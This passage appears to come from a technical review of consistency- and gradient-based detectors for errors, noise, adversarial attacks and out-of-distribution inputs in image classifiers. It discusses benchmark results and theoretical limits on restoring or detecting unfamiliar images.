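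Lust and Condurache point out that GradNorm's target makes it unsuitable for comparing an image with its transformed copy. If the classifier's answer for the original is cat and its output for the copy is (0.02, 0.97, 0.01), the two answers clearly disagree, yet GradNorm would give the copy a high score of 12.7. *Gradient-Based Adversarial and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) also replaces the predicted class, using an artificial "confounding label".

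The Mahalanobis detector uses distances instead of gradients. For each layer, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, average the activations of each feature over the image, then compute the mean μ_c of these features for every class c in the training set. They also compute one covariance matrix Σ for all classes, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The squared distance of a new image with features f from class c is

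(f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

The inverse covariance gives more weight to deviations in features that normally vary little. If two features vary independently, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, a deviation of 1 adds 0.25 to the squared distance for the first and 4 for the second. The detector measures the distance to the nearest class in each layer and combines these distances with a logistic regression. Before measuring, it changes the image very slightly in the direction that reduces the distance. In the original experiments, this change helped separate familiar from unfamiliar images.

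### A stricter test

GIT's experiments cover two network designs, DenseNet and ResNet, and four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and ImageNet. For each combination, Lust and Condurache prepared up to eleven sets of inputs:

- one set of ordinary errors, mixed with an equal number of correctly classified images;
- three sets of noisy images, with Gaussian noise (as in low light), shot noise (from the random arrival of light particles) or impulse noise (from bit errors);
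- four sets of attacked images, using the fast gradient sign method, the basic iterative method, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner;
- three sets of out-of-distribution images.

They left out DeepFool on ImageNet because it calculates gradients for every class, which takes too long with a thousand classes.

The test is demanding for two reasons. The classifier still gets half of the noisy and attacked images right, and those images count as good, so a detector has to do more than recognise the disturbance. The detectors were also trained only on examples of the fast gradient sign method, so every other result shows how well they generalise.

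The effect is most striking for the Mahalanobis detector. Lee and colleagues had also trained it on the fast gradient sign method alone. With a DenseNet on CIFAR-10, they measured an AUROC of 0.999 on that attack and 0.880 on Carlini–Wagner. In GIT's test, with the same network design and dataset, the values were 0.538 and 0.567. On DeepFool attacks, the detector did worse than chance for three of the six classifiers. Lust and Condurache explain that good and bad images in their sets lie close to the decision boundary and are about equally far from the training data. Distance is therefore a poor guide to which side of the boundary an image is on.

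### Results on errors, noise and attacks

Averaging GIT's published results over both network designs and all four datasets gives these AUROCs:

| Inputs | Mahalanobis | GradNorm | GraN | GIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors | 0.670 | 0.628 | 0.831 | 0.858 |
| Noise | 0.652 | 0.663 | 0.840 | 0.917 |
| Attacks | 0.637 | 0.621 | 0.845 | 0.925 |

GIT had the highest average in every row, but its lead over GraN was much smaller for ordinary errors than for noise and attacks. The theory of restoration predicts this, since noise and attacks add something to the image that a transformation might remove. Most of the gain on ordinary errors came from CIFAR-10, where GIT was ahead by 0.08 to 0.09. On CIFAR-100, GraN did slightly better than GIT with the DenseNet (0.818 against 0.796), and the Mahalanobis detector did best with the ResNet (0.842 against GIT's 0.813).

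GIT generalises well after training on one attack. Across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, it averaged 0.918 on ordinary errors and noise, though it was trained on neither. GraN averaged 0.835 under the same conditions and 0.892 in the 2022 experiments, where it was trained on each disturbance separately.

On ImageNet, the advantage over GraN almost disappeared, at about 0.007 for noise and 0.011 for attacks. The absence of the autoencoder there may explain much of the difference, judging by Lust and Condurache's experiments with different combinations of transformations on the CIFAR-10 DenseNet:

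| Transformations | Ordinary errors | Gaussian noise | Impulse noise | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian filter only | 0.792 | 0.832 | 0.853 | 0.937 |
| Autoencoder only | 0.807 | 0.933 | 0.907 | 0.964 |
| Gaussian filter and autoencoder | 0.837 | 0.936 | 0.924 | 0.973 |
| The same plus median filter | 0.863 | 0.950 | 0.973 | 0.985 |
| The same plus Wiener filter | 0.872 | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.988 |

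On noisy images, the autoencoder alone did much better than the Gaussian filter, the only transformation GraN uses. The table also contains some of the best evidence that restoration happens. Adding the median filter raised the AUROC by 0.049 on impulse noise, which it is designed to remove, but by only 0.014 on Gaussian noise. The Wiener filter, which targets sensor noise, improved the result on Gaussian noise and slightly worsened it on impulse noise.

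Using four transformations instead of one raised the AUROC for ordinary errors from 0.792 to 0.872. This gain is harder to explain by restoration, because these images have no added disturbance. Several copies may simply give a better estimate of how strongly the classifier supports its answer, much as averaging the confidence over mirrored and shifted copies did in Kalita and Singh's experiments.

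The classification experiments also don't compare GIT with softmax confidence, the most obvious baseline. GIT's AUROC for ordinary errors on CIFAR-10 was 0.872 with the DenseNet and 0.894 with the ResNet, while Kalita and Singh measured an average of 0.920 for softmax confidence on 14 other CIFAR-10 networks. The networks differ, so this doesn't show that GIT is worse, but there is no evidence that it beats a score that requires no extra computation. The baseline is also missing for noise and attacks, and results from stronger attacks can't replace it because GIT's attacked images lie so close to the boundary.

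The results for ordinary errors are also uncertain because the test sets are small. Each dataset contains the classifier's errors and an equal number of correct answers, and only a tenth of it is used for testing. A CIFAR-10 classifier with 481 errors, like the DenseNet of Liang and colleagues, would leave about 96 test images, so differences of a few hundredths can easily be due to chance.

GIT's advantage on ordinary errors was even less clear when the detectors had to accept 95% of good images. It caught 20% of the DenseNet's ordinary errors on CIFAR-10, compared with 21% for GraN and 30% for GradNorm. On Gaussian noise, GIT caught 83% of the errors and GraN caught 31%. On Carlini–Wagner attacks, GIT caught 94% and GraN caught 75%. None of the attacks were designed to evade GIT.

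### The choice of training examples

GIT's success also depends on which errors it learns from. Lust and Condurache trained it for the CIFAR-10 DenseNet in three ways:

| Test inputs | Trained on ordinary errors | Trained on fast gradient sign attacks | Trained on all eleven sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors | 0.877 | 0.872 | 0.873 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.613 | 0.962 | 0.970 |
| Basic iterative attacks | 0.469 | 0.984 | 0.982 |
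| DeepFool attacks | 0.170 | 0.918 | 0.916 |
| Carlini–Wagner attacks | 0.667 | 0.988 | 0.988 |

A detector trained on ordinary errors detected other ordinary errors well but did badly on nearly everything else. On DeepFool attacks, it usually rated wrong answers as more trustworthy than right ones. Lust and Condurache conclude that ordinary errors don't cover enough of the problem space. There may also have been too few of them. A set of 962 images leaves about 770 for training, while a hundred-layer network produces roughly a hundred norms per stream, so the regressions could easily have picked up accidental patterns.

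Training the detector on the simple attack alone was nearly as good as training it on everything, even for catching ordinary errors. This is convenient because anyone with labelled images and access to the network's weights can produce as many such examples as they need. It's less clear why it works so well. All the noisy and attacked sets have right and wrong answers close to the boundary, so a detector that learns to separate them in one set may be learning something common to all. Real disturbances of varying strength might not be as similar.

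### Object detection

Lust and Condurache also tried GIT on object detection, in which a network locates and classifies each object in an image. They used KITTI, a collection of street scenes recorded from a car, and the Single-Shot Detector, a network that proposes many candidate objects and gives each a confidence. For each candidate, GIT calculates gradients for the predicted class and replaces the network's confidence with its own estimate.

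The measure here is mean average precision, which ranges from 0 to 1. It is high if the network finds most of the objects and gives correct detections higher confidence than false ones. GIT trained only on undisturbed images:

| Source of the confidence | Undisturbed | Gaussian noise | Shot noise | Impulse noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Ten separately trained networks | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
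| Output after Gaussian filter | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Gradients without a transformation | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Gradients after Gaussian filter | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Gradients after Gaussian and median filters | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.48 |

Unlike the classification experiments, this one includes the network's own confidence as a baseline, and GIT clearly beat it. On noisy images, filtering and gradients each helped only a little alone, but combining them worked much better and also outperformed the ten networks. On undisturbed images, gradients without any transformation gave most of the improvement. Lust and Condurache didn't test a version restricted to the last layer here, so a well-chosen function of the outputs and activations might have done just as well.

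## Why an out-of-distribution input cannot be moved back

GIT did well on noise and attacks, but its results on out-of-distribution images were mixed. Lust and Condurache say this is because the transformations are "unable to shift the data point back inside the generalization area", but they offer no proof and treat all out-of-distribution images alike. The claim follows from the definitions for novel classes, but is sometimes false for known classes in an unfamiliar form. The explanation is also incomplete, because the test measures changes in the classifier's answer, and failing to move an image back does not determine whether the answer changes.

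### A novel class has nowhere to go

Lust and Condurache define the generalisation region as part of the problem space, so every image in it has a true label among the classifier's classes. For a classifier of cats, dogs and trucks, a photograph of a monkey is therefore outside the region.

1. "Monkey" is not on the list, so the photograph lies outside the problem space.
2. If a transformation keeps the true label, the copy still shows a monkey.
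3. The copy therefore lies outside the problem space too, and so outside the region.

Condition (B) requires a transformation to keep the input's true label and move the input inside the region. For an input from a novel class, no transformation can do both. This is true regardless of the filter's width, the noise's strength or the network's quality, so adjusting them cannot help. Using several transformations in the hope that one works, as GIT does, cannot help either, because the same argument applies to each.

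A very strong transformation might turn the monkey into something that really looks like a cat. The copy could then lie inside the region, and "cat" would be the right answer for it. But this is not restoration, because the correct label has changed.

The log-odds test of Roth and colleagues requires only that the logit of the true class rise relative to that of the predicted class. An image of a monkey cannot meet even this weaker requirement, because the classifier has no logit for monkeys and so there is no correct class to move the image toward.

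The proof assumes that each image has one true label. A photograph of a monkey sitting on a truck could be labeled as either, and cropping it could leave a picture of just the truck. Li and colleagues point out that many ImageNet photographs contain objects from more than one class. The proof also depends on how the classes are worded, since a monkey does not belong to a novel class if the classifier's classes are "animal" and "vehicle".

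### Known classes in an unfamiliar form

If the correct class is one the classifier can output, a transformation can move an out-of-distribution image back into distribution only if it reverses the particular difference between that image and the training images.

This works for salt-and-pepper noise. A median filter brings the speckled photograph close to the clean one and changes clean photographs only a little, so condition (A) mostly holds. This fits GIT's results, in which adding a median filter helped more on impulse noise than on the other two kinds.

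A filter cannot undo the change from handwritten to typed characters, or from photographs to cartoons. Li and colleagues list both among the changes that preserve the label. Blurring a typed 7 softens its edges, and a median filter rounds its corners, but neither turns it into handwriting. Smoothing a cartoon cat does not give it fur. These images are not familiar pictures with a disturbance added, so a filter has nothing to remove.

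Even a transformation that reverses the difference exactly may be useless for the test. Suppose a network has learned to read white digits on a black background, and someone gives it black digits on white. Inverting the colours restores these images, but inverting every input would also move the ordinary digits out of the region, which violates (A). To invert only the black-on-white images, the detector would first have to identify them, which is close to the task it is meant to perform. The median filter avoids this problem only because it has little effect where there are no specks.

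Restoring an input therefore requires correctly guessing how future images will differ. Someone who can do that can often add such images to the training data, which enlarges the region and may make the test unnecessary. Li and colleagues note that designers already choose network structures and training data to keep predictions the same under such changes. They see a conflict between that aim and using changed predictions as a warning. The conflict is smaller if the detector only has to find wrong answers.

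### What the answer does when restoration fails

The proof shows that every transformed copy of the monkey lies outside the region, so the classifier mislabels every copy. If it answers "cat" before and after smoothing, the test accepts the photograph and misses the error. If the answer changes from "cat" to "dog", the test correctly rejects the photograph, but not because smoothing restored it.

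When a transformation restores an adversarial image, the classifier labels the copy correctly, so the label must differ from the wrong one it gave the attacked image. For an image from a novel class, the theory makes no prediction about whether the label will change. That depends on the margin between the two largest logits and the displacement that the transformation causes, which are the two quantities in Kalita and Singh's limit.

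A simple model shows how much the margin matters. Suppose that adding noise changes the gap between the two leading logits by a random amount, normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The answer changes if the gap falls below zero. Ignoring all other classes, this gives:

| Gap between the two logits | Softmax confidence | Noisy copies with a changed answer |
|---|---|---|
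| 0.5 | 0.62 | 31% |
| 1 | 0.73 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.88 | 2.3% |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.003% |
| 10 | 0.99995 | practically none |

This calculation does not depend on the true class. An image of a monkey misclassified as a cat with a gap of 10 is as stable as an image of a real cat with the same gap. When the gap is small, the noise does reveal the misclassification, but the low softmax confidence would have revealed it without any noisy copies.

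### Why wrong answers can be so confident

Many networks tend towards large gaps far from their training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove this for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. As long as the same units stay positive, such a network computes each logit as a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant:

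z_k = v_k·x + a_k

The space of inputs therefore splits into a finite number of flat-sided pieces, each with its own weights v_k and constants a_k. Now multiply an input x by a growing number α, which moves it away from zero in a straight line. The pieces are convex, so a line that leaves one can never return to it. Since there are only finitely many pieces, the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From there on, the gap between classes k and j is

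α(v_k − v_j)·x + (a_k − a_j)

and it grows in proportion to α. The softmax confidence therefore approaches 1. This holds for almost every direction, provided that no two classes have identical weights in the final piece.

Suppose the three values of v_k·x are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the constants are zero. At α = 1 the confidence is 0.37, barely above chance. It rises to 0.67 at α = 10 and to 0.99995 at α = 100, even though the input has moved away from the training data.

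By the same formula, adding noise η changes the gap by (v_k − v_j)·η, which doesn't depend on α. As α increases, the gap keeps growing while the effect of the noise stays the same, so the share of noisy copies with a changed answer falls towards zero.

This reasoning doesn't apply to mirroring or smoothing, because they change a large input in proportion to its size. The mirror image of a distant input lies in a different direction. The network also becomes very confident in that direction, but the theorem does not determine whether it predicts the same class.

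The theorem is also of limited relevance to pictures, because pixel values have a fixed range and a picture therefore cannot move away from the training data indefinitely. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't apply to images directly, but they found that the effect can appear within the range. They multiplied random noise images by the smallest factor that made a network 99.9% confident, which was typically 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 classifier and 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits. After they moved the values back into the permitted range, the confidence was still above 0.95 for at least 98.7% of the images on each of four datasets. With a factor of 8.1, about 88% of the colour values end up at the maximum, so the images are mostly white with coloured specks, and a camera is unlikely to produce them.

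Photographs of unfamiliar things gave less extreme results. The table shows the average confidence of two CIFAR-10 classifiers. The second was also trained on noise images, to give all ten classes equal probability on those images and on the worst cases near them.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Also trained on noise |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.948 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.800 | 0.263 |
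| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.764 |
| Classrooms (LSUN) | 0.738 | 0.745 |
| Smoothed noise | 0.825 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise the confidence | 1.000 | 0.112 |

With ordinary training, unfamiliar photographs had lower confidence than familiar ones, so the theorem only partly explains stable wrong answers on real photographs. In the two-class model above, a confidence of 0.764 corresponds to a gap of 1.2, and the classifier's answer would change on 12% of the noisy copies. At a confidence of 0.949, it would change on 0.2%. A test with noise therefore has some signal, but the classifier would still give the same wrong answer on most copies of a typical unfamiliar image.

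Other networks are more confident on out-of-distribution inputs than those of Hein and colleagues. Abbasi and Gagné (2018), in *Out-Distribution Training Confers Robustness to Deep Neural Networks*, report that a digit classifier had an average confidence of about 0.86 on printed letters. Their CIFAR-10 classifier averaged about 0.91 on CIFAR-100 images, even though they had removed the groups of classes most similar to those in CIFAR-10. Hein and colleagues trained all their networks with a penalty on large weights, which is known to reduce overconfidence and may explain part of the difference.

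The last column of the table shows that training on noise solved the problem for noise and mostly solved it for house numbers, but made almost no difference for CIFAR-100 or classrooms. A classifier with low confidence far from its training data can evidently still be confident on unfamiliar photographs that share the general structure of familiar ones.

Low confidence wouldn't necessarily help a consistency test. Hein and colleagues prove that another kind of network, which adds up bell-shaped functions centred on the training images, gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the data. Softmax confidence would flag such inputs, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence would not, because the outputs before and after the transformation would both be nearly even and so would hardly differ.

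### Features the network ignores

An answer can also stay the same because the network does not respond to the features that set the novel class apart. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) shows how much information a classifier can ignore. Its network turns a picture into an equally long list of numbers, from which the picture can be recovered exactly. A thousand of these numbers serve as the logits for the ImageNet classes, and the classifier ignores the rest. The network misclassified 29.5% of the test images, about as many as ResNet-18, a standard design.

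They then took the logits from one picture and all the remaining numbers from another, and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second picture but had exactly the same logits as the first. They could thus replace nearly everything a person would see without changing any of the thousand probabilities. To check that this wasn't peculiar to their design, they used gradients to search for such pictures on an ordinary network, ResNet-152. They found the same failure, with logits that matched approximately.

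Jacobsen and colleagues attribute this to the cross-entropy loss, which trains a network to use enough information to predict the label, but not to use all the features of the class. If fur is enough to separate cats from trucks, the loss does not require the network to learn the shape of a cat's snout. That would explain why the network that Li and colleagues trained on airplanes, cats and trucks confused dogs with cats.

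Suppose this network responds only to fur, wheels and wings. A dog has fur, mirroring the image keeps the fur, and smoothing removes about as much of it from a dog as from a cat. Each copy of the dog then produces the same response as the corresponding copy of a cat. No score computed from these responses can separate the two animals, whether it is a divergence, a gradient norm or a learned detector's output. Adding transformations helps only if one of them has a different effect on dogs than on cats in some feature the network uses.

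Artificial pictures show what a network can ignore, but not how often it ignores something important in real photographs. Li and colleagues measured this more directly by training a simple linear classifier to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones using a network's internal features. A real detector cannot be trained this way because it has no unfamiliar examples. Even with features from one of the largest image networks, trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC stayed below 0.95 on a difficult set of novel classes. They treat the remaining error as irreducible, although a more flexible classifier might have separated more of the images.

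Large networks' features contain most of the necessary information, and the greater difficulty is knowing which ones matter. Restricting the Mahalanobis detector to the most useful features raised its AUROC by more than 0.10 on average, but Li and colleagues had to use the unfamiliar images to select them. The features that worked best for one set of novel classes made detection worse on photographs of textures and photographs of plants and animals.

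Training a classifier to be more stable can increase its invariance. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) took classifiers trained to keep their answers under small changes to handwritten digits, and looked for changes within the same limits that would make a person see a different digit. One method altered about 26 pixels on average and changed the digit people saw in 55% of cases. The other could alter every pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and succeeded in 21% of cases. On the successful images, the robust classifiers agreed with people less than 58% of the time for the first method and less than 5% for the second. They were also more vulnerable to these changes than classifiers without robust training.

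If a classifier first turns every pixel brighter than 0.5 white and every other pixel black, most small changes to the input have no effect on it. But this step can also erase a faint stroke that turns a 1 into a 4 for a human reader. A consistency test on such a classifier therefore produces fewer false alarms on good inputs, but leaves more errors that no transformation exposes. The experiments cover only handwritten digits, so the size of the effect on photographs is unclear.

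### Forcing the input into familiar territory

A generative model, which produces images like those it trained on, seems to offer a way around the novel-class proof. If it trained only on images of cats, dogs and trucks, a perfect model would turn any input into an image of one of them. Its output would then always lie in the problem space and probably in the generalisation region.

The model can move an out-of-distribution picture back into the distribution only by changing what the picture shows. Given a photograph of a monkey, it might produce a cat. The classifier then correctly labels the copy "cat", and the test rejects the photograph only if the classifier gave the original a different label. If the classifier also called the monkey a cat, the two labels agree and the test accepts the wrong one.

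The test catches a novel input when the model and the classifier disagree about the nearest known class. If both chose at random among ten classes, they would disagree 90% of the time, so the test would catch 90% of novel inputs. If they agreed on 80% of novel inputs, it would catch only 20%. They seem likely to agree when both respond to similar features, such as fur. The test works better on adversarial examples, because the attack has pushed the classifier's first answer away from what the picture shows, and there is a familiar original for the model to return the input to.

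The autoencoder in GIT gives weak evidence on this point. Lust and Condurache tested the autoencoder and the Gaussian filter separately on a CIFAR-10 network. The autoencoder had been far ahead on noisy images, but its AUROC was lower than the filter's on TinyImageNet (0.750 against 0.831) and LSUN scenes (0.769 against 0.859), and almost equal on house numbers (0.708 against 0.704). One would expect this reversal if the autoencoder made unfamiliar content look more familiar. But one can't tell from the scores what the copies looked like, and a simple autoencoder may also reproduce an unfamiliar image as a blurred version of itself.

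A test can also compare the two images instead of the classifier's two answers. If the transformation turns a monkey into a cat, the image has changed a great deal, even if the classifier labels both versions "cat". MagNet's rejection step already used this comparison, and newer detectors make it with diffusion models, but the comparison does not rely on restoration.

### Limits on any detector

The novel-class proof rules out restoring an input, but it does not rule out detection in general. Other general results limit what a detector can learn from familiar images alone. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study inputs whose classes are not on the classifier's list. They call detection learnable if a single algorithm, given enough familiar data, comes arbitrarily close to the best available detector for every combination of familiar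 and unfamiliar sources under consideration.

Out-of-distribution detection is not learnable in general if the familiar and unfamiliar sources can overlap. Suppose a tenth of the images from each source come from a shared pool. A detector that accepts the pool misses a tenth of the unfamiliar images, and one that rejects the pool rejects a tenth of the familiar ones. Accepting is better if 1% of all inputs are unfamiliar, and rejecting is better if 90% are. The training data contain no unfamiliar images, so a detector can't learn from them which choice is better. The AUROC does not depend on the percentage of unfamiliar inputs, but Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable in general by that measure either, because different unfamiliar sources can overlap with different parts of the familiar one.

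Detection can be unlearnable even when in-distribution and out-of-distribution data do not overlap. Fang and colleagues prove that, for detectors based on fully connected networks, detection is learnable across all non-overlapping sources only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but a CIFAR image can take 256^3072 forms, or about 10^7398, which is far too many for the guarantee to be of practical use. They conclude that different situations need different algorithms because no single method will work everywhere.

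Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They confirm that a lack of overlap is not enough to make detection learnable, even if the algorithm can use as many training images as each case requires, because any finite set of images could have come from infinitely many sources, some of which leave out images that others include. But detection becomes learnable if every unfamiliar input is more than a known distance τ from every familiar one. The detector can then accept an input exactly when it lies within τ of some training image. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the training set grows.

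This may explain why detectors do well on benchmarks where the two sources look very different. It helps less with similar classes, such as dogs and cats. Separating all dogs from all cats would require a suitable distance measure, and a network that was never trained to distinguish them may not provide one.

*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) restates a theorem that applies to any detector that reduces an image to a single score, provided that different images can share a score. A new source can then keep the share of images at each score the same but change which images have that score. For example, if the familiar source delivers cats and trucks with a score of 0.2, the new source could deliver only trucks at that score. Because the distribution of scores is unchanged, a detector that rejects 5% of familiar images also rejects 5% of the new ones. GIT measures many gradient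 norms but combines them into one probability, so the theorem covers it too.

Collecting unlabelled images while the classifier is in use does not remove the difficulty either. According to *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), familiar images that have gradually changed can produce exactly the same observations as new images that resemble unusual familiar ones. A detector that adjusts its threshold without labels therefore cannot distinguish the two cases.

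All these results are about worst cases, and a detector can still work well on the images it receives in practice. Li and colleagues make the more practical criticism that common detectors measure the wrong thing. Softmax confidence measures how clearly the classifier's scores favor one known class, and feature distance measures how unusual the features are, but neither measures whether the image comes from a different source than the training data. The same criticism applies to a consistency test, which measures whether the prediction depends on something the transformation changes.

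Modelling the familiar data more accurately does not fix this. Li and colleagues show this with single numbers instead of images. Familiar numbers follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and unfamiliar ones have a mean of 2. A detector that uses the exact familiar distribution and rejects improbable numbers has an AUROC of 0.855. A model that wrongly puts the familiar mean far below zero scores higher, at 0.921, because it assigns lower probabilities to larger numbers. But if the unfamiliar numbers had a mean of −2, the wrong model's AUROC would be 0.079. The best detector depends on where the unfamiliar inputs lie, which cannot be learned from the familiar data.

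The most direct remedy is to add a class for "anything else". This also removes the premise of the novel-class proof, because the classifier then has a correct label for a monkey. Abbasi and Gagné added such a class to their two classifiers and trained it on some of the letters and CIFAR-100 images. The classifiers then assigned 99.96% of the remaining letters and 95.4% of the remaining CIFAR-100 images to it. But those test images came from the same sources as the training examples.

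Li and colleagues tried the method on classes the network had not seen. They trained it to recognise keyboards and porcupines, plus an extra class for everything else, with cups and skyscrapers as examples. The network correctly assigned bottles and cans to the extra class but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. A hamster that the network calls a porcupine is again outside the generalisation region. Restoring it is no longer impossible by definition, but would require a transformation that makes the hamster look more like a cup or a skyscraper.

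## What measurements on out-of-distribution inputs show

No transformation can restore an image from a novel class, but a consistency test can still flag the image if the classifier's answer changes for some other reason. Only experiments can show how often that happens. Results so far vary widely, and the same detector can work well on one classifier and do barely better than chance on another.

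### GIT on unfamiliar images

Lust and Condurache tested GIT on three sets of out-of-distribution images per classifier. For the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers, they used SVHN (house numbers), TinyImageNet and LSUN (scenes). For the SVHN classifiers, they replaced SVHN with CIFAR-10. For the ImageNet classifiers, they used iNaturalist (plants and animals), Places and SUN (both scenes). The good inputs were always in-distribution images that the classifier got right, and they again trained the detectors only on fast gradient sign attacks.

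The contrast with attacks is clearest for the CIFAR-10 ResNet. GIT had an AUROC of 0.987 on Carlini–Wagner attacks but 0.764 on house numbers. With the threshold set to accept 95% of good images, it caught 94% of the attack images and 8% of the house numbers. The Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the known classes, had an AUROC of 0.968 on the house numbers and caught 89% of them.

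Softmax confidence also seems to do better than GIT here. Lust and Condurache didn't test it, but they took this ResNet from Lee and colleagues, who found that softmax confidence caught 32% of the house numbers, with an AUROC of 0.899. Lee and colleagues' familiar images included some that the classifier got wrong, which makes the task harder for softmax confidence, so the real gap is probably larger.

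Averaged over the three sets of unfamiliar images, the AUROCs for all eight classifiers were:

| Classifier | Mahalanobis | GradNorm | GraN | GIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.837 | 0.670 | 0.759 | 0.842 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 0.337 | 0.923 | 0.798 | 0.810 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 0.706 | 0.554 | 0.756 | 0.756 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 0.307 | 0.721 | 0.771 | 0.625 |
| SVHN, ResNet | 0.959 | 0.566 | 0.945 | 0.933 |
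| SVHN, DenseNet | 0.913 | 0.649 | 0.942 | 0.940 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.436 | 0.908 | 0.901 | 0.911 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet | 0.507 | 0.902 | 0.952 | 0.956 |

GIT had the highest AUROC in 10 of the 24 individual tests. It did worst on the CIFAR-100 DenseNet, with AUROCs of 0.718 on house numbers, 0.578 on TinyImageNet and 0.580 on LSUN. At the 95% setting it caught fewer than 1% of the TinyImageNet and LSUN images, while rejecting images at random would have caught 5%.

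The ImageNet results are the best evidence for GIT. Its AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.93 with the ResNet and between 0.95 and 0.96 with the DenseNet, so a consistency test can clearly separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones without restoring them. It is less clear that the transformations are responsible, because GraN, which uses a single Gaussian filter, came within 0.012 of GIT in all six ImageNet tests. Softmax confidence may also perform nearly as well. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.907 for it across 56 ImageNet classifiers, also counting only correctly classified images as good. That study used different networks and mostly different unfamiliar images, so the comparison is rough.

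### What the extra transformations add

GIT differs from GraN mainly in its additional transformations, which raised the average AUROC by about 0.08 on noise and attacks. On out-of-distribution images, GIT averaged 0.847 and GraN 0.853. The CIFAR-100 DenseNet classifier has a large influence on these averages. Without it, GIT would lead by 0.878 to 0.865, which is still a much smaller gain than on noise and attacks.

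Lust and Condurache also added the transformations one at a time on the CIFAR-10 DenseNet:

| Transformations | House numbers | TinyImageNet | LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian filter only | 0.704 | 0.831 | 0.859 |
| Gaussian filter and autoencoder | 0.699 | 0.786 | 0.811 |
| The same plus median filter | 0.751 | 0.827 | 0.862 |
| The same plus Wiener filter | 0.739 | 0.837 | 0.854 |

The paper concludes that more transformations improve detection. This broadly holds for noise, where going from one transformation to four raised the average AUROC from 0.828 to 0.958. On the unfamiliar images, it rose only from 0.798 to 0.810, and adding the autoencoder made all three results worse.

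The theory of restoration predicts this pattern, since a photograph of a house number contains no disturbance for a filter to undo. However, the regression that combines the four transformations was trained on attacks. If it had also been trained on unfamiliar images, it might have weighted the transformations differently and made better use of them.

### New classes in familiar surroundings

House numbers look very different from the objects in CIFAR-10. In practice, a classifier may more often receive images of a new class that looks much like the known ones. Bahat and Shakhnarovich tested this case by training a classifier on eight of the ten STL-10 classes and then running it on images from all ten.

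They also needed examples of novel classes to train their detector, but could not use the two removed classes. So they removed two more classes, trained a new classifier on the remaining six, and recorded its outputs on images of all eight. They repeated this for each of the 28 possible pairs and trained the detector on the combined outputs, in which every class is sometimes known and sometimes novel. They then applied the detector to the original eight-class classifier.

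They repeated the whole procedure for ten choices of the two removed classes. Softmax confidence had an average AUROC of 0.715, and a detector that saw only the original image's logits did no better, at 0.716. Adding the logits of five transformed copies raised the average to 0.762. The improvement ranged from 0.036 to 0.056 across the ten choices, so the choice of classes is unlikely to explain it.

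These figures measure error detection as well as novelty detection, because Bahat and Shakhnarovich also counted misclassified images of known classes as novel. They did so because a user would want to reject both kinds of image. The classifiers were right on only 57.4% of the images of known classes. If all ten classes are equally common, images of known classes make up 80% of the total. Misclassified ones then make up 34% of the total and images of new classes 20%, so almost two thirds of the images counted as novel were ordinary errors.

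The improvement of 0.046 could thus come from either group. If detection of the novel images didn't improve, the AUROC on ordinary errors must have risen by 0.073, more than twice the 0.032 gained from transformations on another STL-10 classifier's ordinary errors. If the AUROC on ordinary errors rose by 0.032 here too, the AUROC on novel images must have risen by about 0.07. This second case seems more likely, but the two classifiers differ a lot in accuracy, and separate figures for the two groups would have settled the question.

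Bahat and Shakhnarovich also tested images from other datasets, using classifiers trained on all ten STL-10 classes. Half of the test images were from STL-10, and the other half were house numbers or CIFAR-100 images. Misclassified STL-10 images still counted as novel but made up less than a quarter of the novel inputs. On a classifier with standard training, the detector barely beat softmax confidence, scoring 0.825 against 0.818 on house numbers and 0.818 against 0.802 on CIFAR-100.

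The result was much better for a classifier also trained on adversarial examples. On house numbers, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.745 and the detector had one of 0.902, although the detector's training included no unfamiliar images. This is one of the largest reported advantages for a transformation test on out-of-distribution images. Bahat and Shakhnarovich report no result for a detector without the transformed copies, so the improvement may come partly from better use of the original logits.

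### Consistency on large networks

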